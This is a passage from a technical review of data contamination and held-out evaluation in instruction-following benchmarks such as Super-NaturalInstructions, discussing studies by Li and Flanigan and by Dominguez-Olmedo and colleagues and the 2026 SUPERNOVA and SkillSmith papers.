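If the pretraining text includes this pair and its label, both of which Wang and colleagues print in their paper, the instance has leaked and the model may simply remember the answer. If it includes only other COPA pairs with their labels, the instance is new but the task is not, which is called task contamination. A model that has seen nothing from COPA may still have been trained to judge causes and effects on other datasets. A held-out category is supposed to exclude all three kinds of exposure.

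Leaked instances are the easiest to look for. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for a model that works in a computer terminal with 3,251 test problems, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Matching text alone is not enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that paraphrased test items can escape detection this way, and that a dataset derived from a benchmark can leak the benchmark's content without repeating its wording. Even a perfect search for copied problems would not show how much a model has trained on problems of the same kind.

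### Datasets released before and after the training data

Developers often do not publish their pretraining data, so Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used dataset release dates to judge what a model could have seen. A dataset released after the model's training text was collected should be new to the model, while an older one may not be. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and open models such as OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. Three of them, RTE, COPA and CB, are also sources of official test tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions.

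One study compared 192 combinations of model and dataset against the majority baseline, which gives every item the dataset's most common label. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 combinations and newer in 56. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt.

Li and Flanigan also asked the models to write out training examples for each dataset, which many instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 could do. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer and the model produced no examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these.

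This looks like strong evidence that much apparent zero-shot ability comes from contamination, but the 51 combinations draw on only seven datasets. Models without instruction tuning could not follow the request for examples, so their failure to produce any is only weak evidence that their training data contained none. The newer datasets may also be harder. Li and Flanigan found no relationship between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it. However, a task can be easy to learn from thousands of labelled examples and still be hard to do from an instruction, for instance if its labels have unusual definitions.

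The results for open models are the most relevant to smaller models. Their average score stayed close to the majority baseline even on datasets from before 2021, and rose only slightly with newer training data. Any information about the older tasks in their training data did not help them much. GPT-3 improved much more, with later versions doing far better on the older datasets.

Contamination during instruction tuning may have a larger effect. Li and Flanigan searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two tuned versions of LLaMA, for examples of the 16 tasks. In five cases they found between 4 and 33 examples, and the tuned model scored about 10 points higher than LLaMA on average. In the 18 cases where they searched and found none, the tuned model scored about 2 points lower on average. But the changes in those 18 cases ranged from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 24, so the five gains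 could have other causes.

Li and Flanigan also got text-davinci-001, the InstructGPT model that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison in the original Super-NaturalInstructions paper, to generate examples of RTE and CB. These datasets supply only two of the 119 English test tasks, so training on them could hardly have changed the model's average of 52.1. The examples also did not have to match real data, so the model may have learned what the tasks look like without training on them.

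### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied the broader kind of exposure, where a model has been trained on the kind of task but not necessarily on the test data. This makes models hard to compare, though they do not consider it cheating. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023.

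To compare models fairly, they fitted an equation that accounts for the amount of computation used in pretraining:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c_e$ is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, $\alpha$ is how fast they then rise, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at the same compute. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

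They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

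Leaked test answers could also have given newer models an advantage, so the researchers changed the format of the questions. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. In the multiple-choice format, it sees all the options and picks one. The table shows the size of the gap between newer and older models, in points:

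| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models had an advantage only in multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped them in both formats, so they were probably better at handling multiple choice without knowing more. Similarly, Kung and Peng found that T5-large improved on classification mainly by learning to give valid labels.

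Practice also reduced the compute at which models began to score above guessing on MMLU, from about that of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to about that of the 410-million-parameter version after 64,000 practice examples. A small model can therefore fail an unfamiliar kind of test mostly because it lacks practice, and a recent small model that does well on the benchmark's held-out categories has not necessarily become better at following new instructions.

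One recommendation is to give all models the same task-specific training before comparing them. This works for comparing knowledge or mathematical skill, but it would defeat the purpose of a benchmark for unseen tasks. If a model were trained on cause-effect classification, for example, its score on that task would be closer to a supervised upper bound than to a measure of cross-task generalisation.

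### SUPERNOVA: training on the benchmark to improve reasoning

By 2026 some researchers were using Super-NaturalInstructions mainly as training data. *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used it for reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers and learns from a reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

For each question, the model writes eight answers. Training makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the average for the group of $G = 8$:

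$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If two of the eight answers are correct, they get a value of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore tested the model on each question beforehand and removed those it always or never got right.

They asked Claude Opus 4.6 which of the benchmark's tasks were suitable for training reasoning, and took a random sample of 83. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the instances as questions with a single checkable answer, often as multiple choice with up to ten options.

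To find the most useful tasks, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on each of the 83 tasks separately. They tested the results on a small part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and measured pass@8, the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. Training on the best task, deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim, gave 21.5%. The worst, a task about short stories, gave 13.9%, and several tasks made the model worse. Neither a task's similarity to the test questions nor its difficulty predicted its usefulness well, which agrees with Siboni and Rostami's results on neuroscience tasks.

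Suvarna and colleagues then compared two ways of combining tasks. One took the tasks with the best average score on BBEH. The other took the best training tasks for each of the 23 test tasks and merged the lists. These are the pass@8 scores:

| Number of top tasks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 21.5 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| Best for each test task | 18.3 | 22.8 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 20.2 |

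They chose the setting with the highest score, 22.8, which used the top two tasks for each test task, 31 distinct tasks in all. But the scores in that row vary so irregularly that this setting may have scored highest by chance. The single best task alone scored only 1.3 points lower.

The rankings also look unreliable for some test tasks. Multistep arithmetic and temporal sequences have the same five best training tasks in the same order, starting with MC-TACO's task of answering questions about how long events last. This is probably because many training tasks tied on these tests, perhaps because the model got almost nothing right after training on any of them.

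The researchers also tried to make the training questions harder without changing their answers. They used GPT-5-mini to add material such as a misleading hint, a flawed line of reasoning or a long irrelevant passage, then trained the model on an equal mix of original and altered questions. None of the eight kinds of change they report improved the score. Among these, the score was highest with misleading hints, at 22.6, and lowest with a new rule for the model to learn, at 18.3.

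#### Gains on other benchmarks

Suvarna and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the final dataset of 25,000 instances. On the BBEH questions they had not used for selection, pass@8 rose by a relative 64% for the smallest model and 44% for the largest. They give absolute scores for only 13 of the 23 tasks, on which the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 25.8 to 46.8. They picked those 13 because the gains were substantial, so the average gain over all 23 must be smaller.

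Four benchmarks were not used in the selection. The next table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-0.6B after short training runs of equal length. Nemotron-CrossThink is another dataset for training reasoning, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Training data | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ZebraLogic | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 52.4 | 34.4 | 71.9 |
| Nemotron-CrossThink | 55.7 | 69.9 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
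| SUPERNOVA | 56.2 | 81.5 | 49.4 | 71.4 |

Most of SUPERNOVA's lead over Nemotron-CrossThink comes from BBH. BBH is the benchmark most like BBEH, the harder counterpart used for selection.

With eight attempts, guessing can also score well. A model that guesses independently among $k$ options has a chance of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^8$$

of being right at least once. With ten options, as most MMLU-Pro questions have, this is 57%, about what the model scored before and after training. With two options it is over 99%. A model that merely learned to finish its reasoning and choose an option could therefore gain a lot on pass@8. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SUPERNOVA also beat Nemotron-CrossThink on BBEH by 42%, again in relative terms, when the model had only one attempt.

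#### Were the test tasks new?

The models did not train on BBEH questions, so its tasks were unseen in the narrow sense, but their categories were not held out. The researchers chose the training tasks by how much they helped with each of the 23 BBEH tasks, using labelled questions from those tasks. Some training tasks also closely resemble the test tasks. For example, BBEH tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and two of the 31 training tasks cover the same skill.

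The other benchmarks were less familiar to the model, but not entirely new. Two of the 31 training tasks are mathematical word problems, and another is arithmetic with redefined symbols, although Suvarna and colleagues describe the 4-billion-parameter model's 3.8-point gain on MATH500 as transfer to mathematics without mathematical training. The 21-point gain on ZebraLogic is better evidence of transfer, because none of the training tasks is a logic puzzle of that kind.

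Eight of SUPERNOVA's 31 training tasks also come from the official test set, including the most useful one, which Wang and colleagues classed as textual entailment. A test of these models on the benchmark's held-out categories would have to leave out textual entailment, coreference resolution, cause-effect classification and word analogy, which together make up 53 of the 119 English test tasks.

### SkillSmith and the difficulty of the tasks

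*SkillSmith* (Dery, Tjandra and colleagues, 2026) used 875 of the benchmark's tasks and held out ten for testing. Its method uses "prefixes", which are short sets of learned values that a model reads before its input. They adapt the model to a task without changing its parameters. The SkillSmith model, a version of Gemma 3 4B, takes the prefixes and descriptions of two known tasks, along with information about a new task, and generates a prefix for the new one.

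A program ranks the training tasks by similarity to the new one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the two most relevant as the known tasks. The method therefore depends on related tasks being in the training set, and the researchers held out individual tasks rather than whole categories. The information about a new task can also include solved examples, so this is not a test of following a definition alone.

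The researchers compared methods by how well they predicted the correct outputs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If methods $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected share of tasks on which $i$ does better is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A method with a 400-point lead wins about 10 times out of 11. The ratings compare the methods with each other but don't measure how well any of them did the tasks, so they aren't comparable with Tk-Instruct's ROUGE-L scores.

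Without further training on the new task, a SkillSmith model trained only on the benchmark did worse than putting solved examples in the prompt. SkillSmith beat that baseline when trained instead on about 17,000 tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had created by combining pairs of the benchmark's tasks, and did better still when trained on both sets. The synthetic tasks might have leaked information about the test, because the caption to the results says that the ten test tasks "also did feature" in making them. This is probably a slip for "did not", since the same sentence describes the test tasks as strictly held out.

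When the researchers fine-tuned each method's prefix on the new task, the best three methods did about equally well. Dery and colleagues suggest this is because each task has about a thousand instances to learn from, and because the benchmark mainly contains basic tasks, such as simple sentiment classification or joining characters, that are "arguably trivial" for current base models.

The second explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. After fine-tuning, the ten tasks are no longer unseen, and even BART-base could already do many of the 2021 tasks well after training on their labelled data. A model that does a task well after training on a thousand labelled instances may not be able to do it from a definition.

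### What a current score would mean

Neither Suvarna and colleagues nor Dery and colleagues scored their models on the official 119 tasks, and Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh used the benchmark only as training data. So none of these papers shows how a current small model compares with the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, which scored 54.3.

A higher score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that the model follows unfamiliar definitions better, or that it trained on the test tasks in pretraining or through a collection like Flan 2022. One way to separate these possibilities is to start from an older model with published pretraining data, such as one of the Pythia models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the Pythia data are unlikely to contain much material resembling the tests. Testing a current model would require new tasks, written after its developers had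 gathered their data and from categories that its tuning data do not cover.
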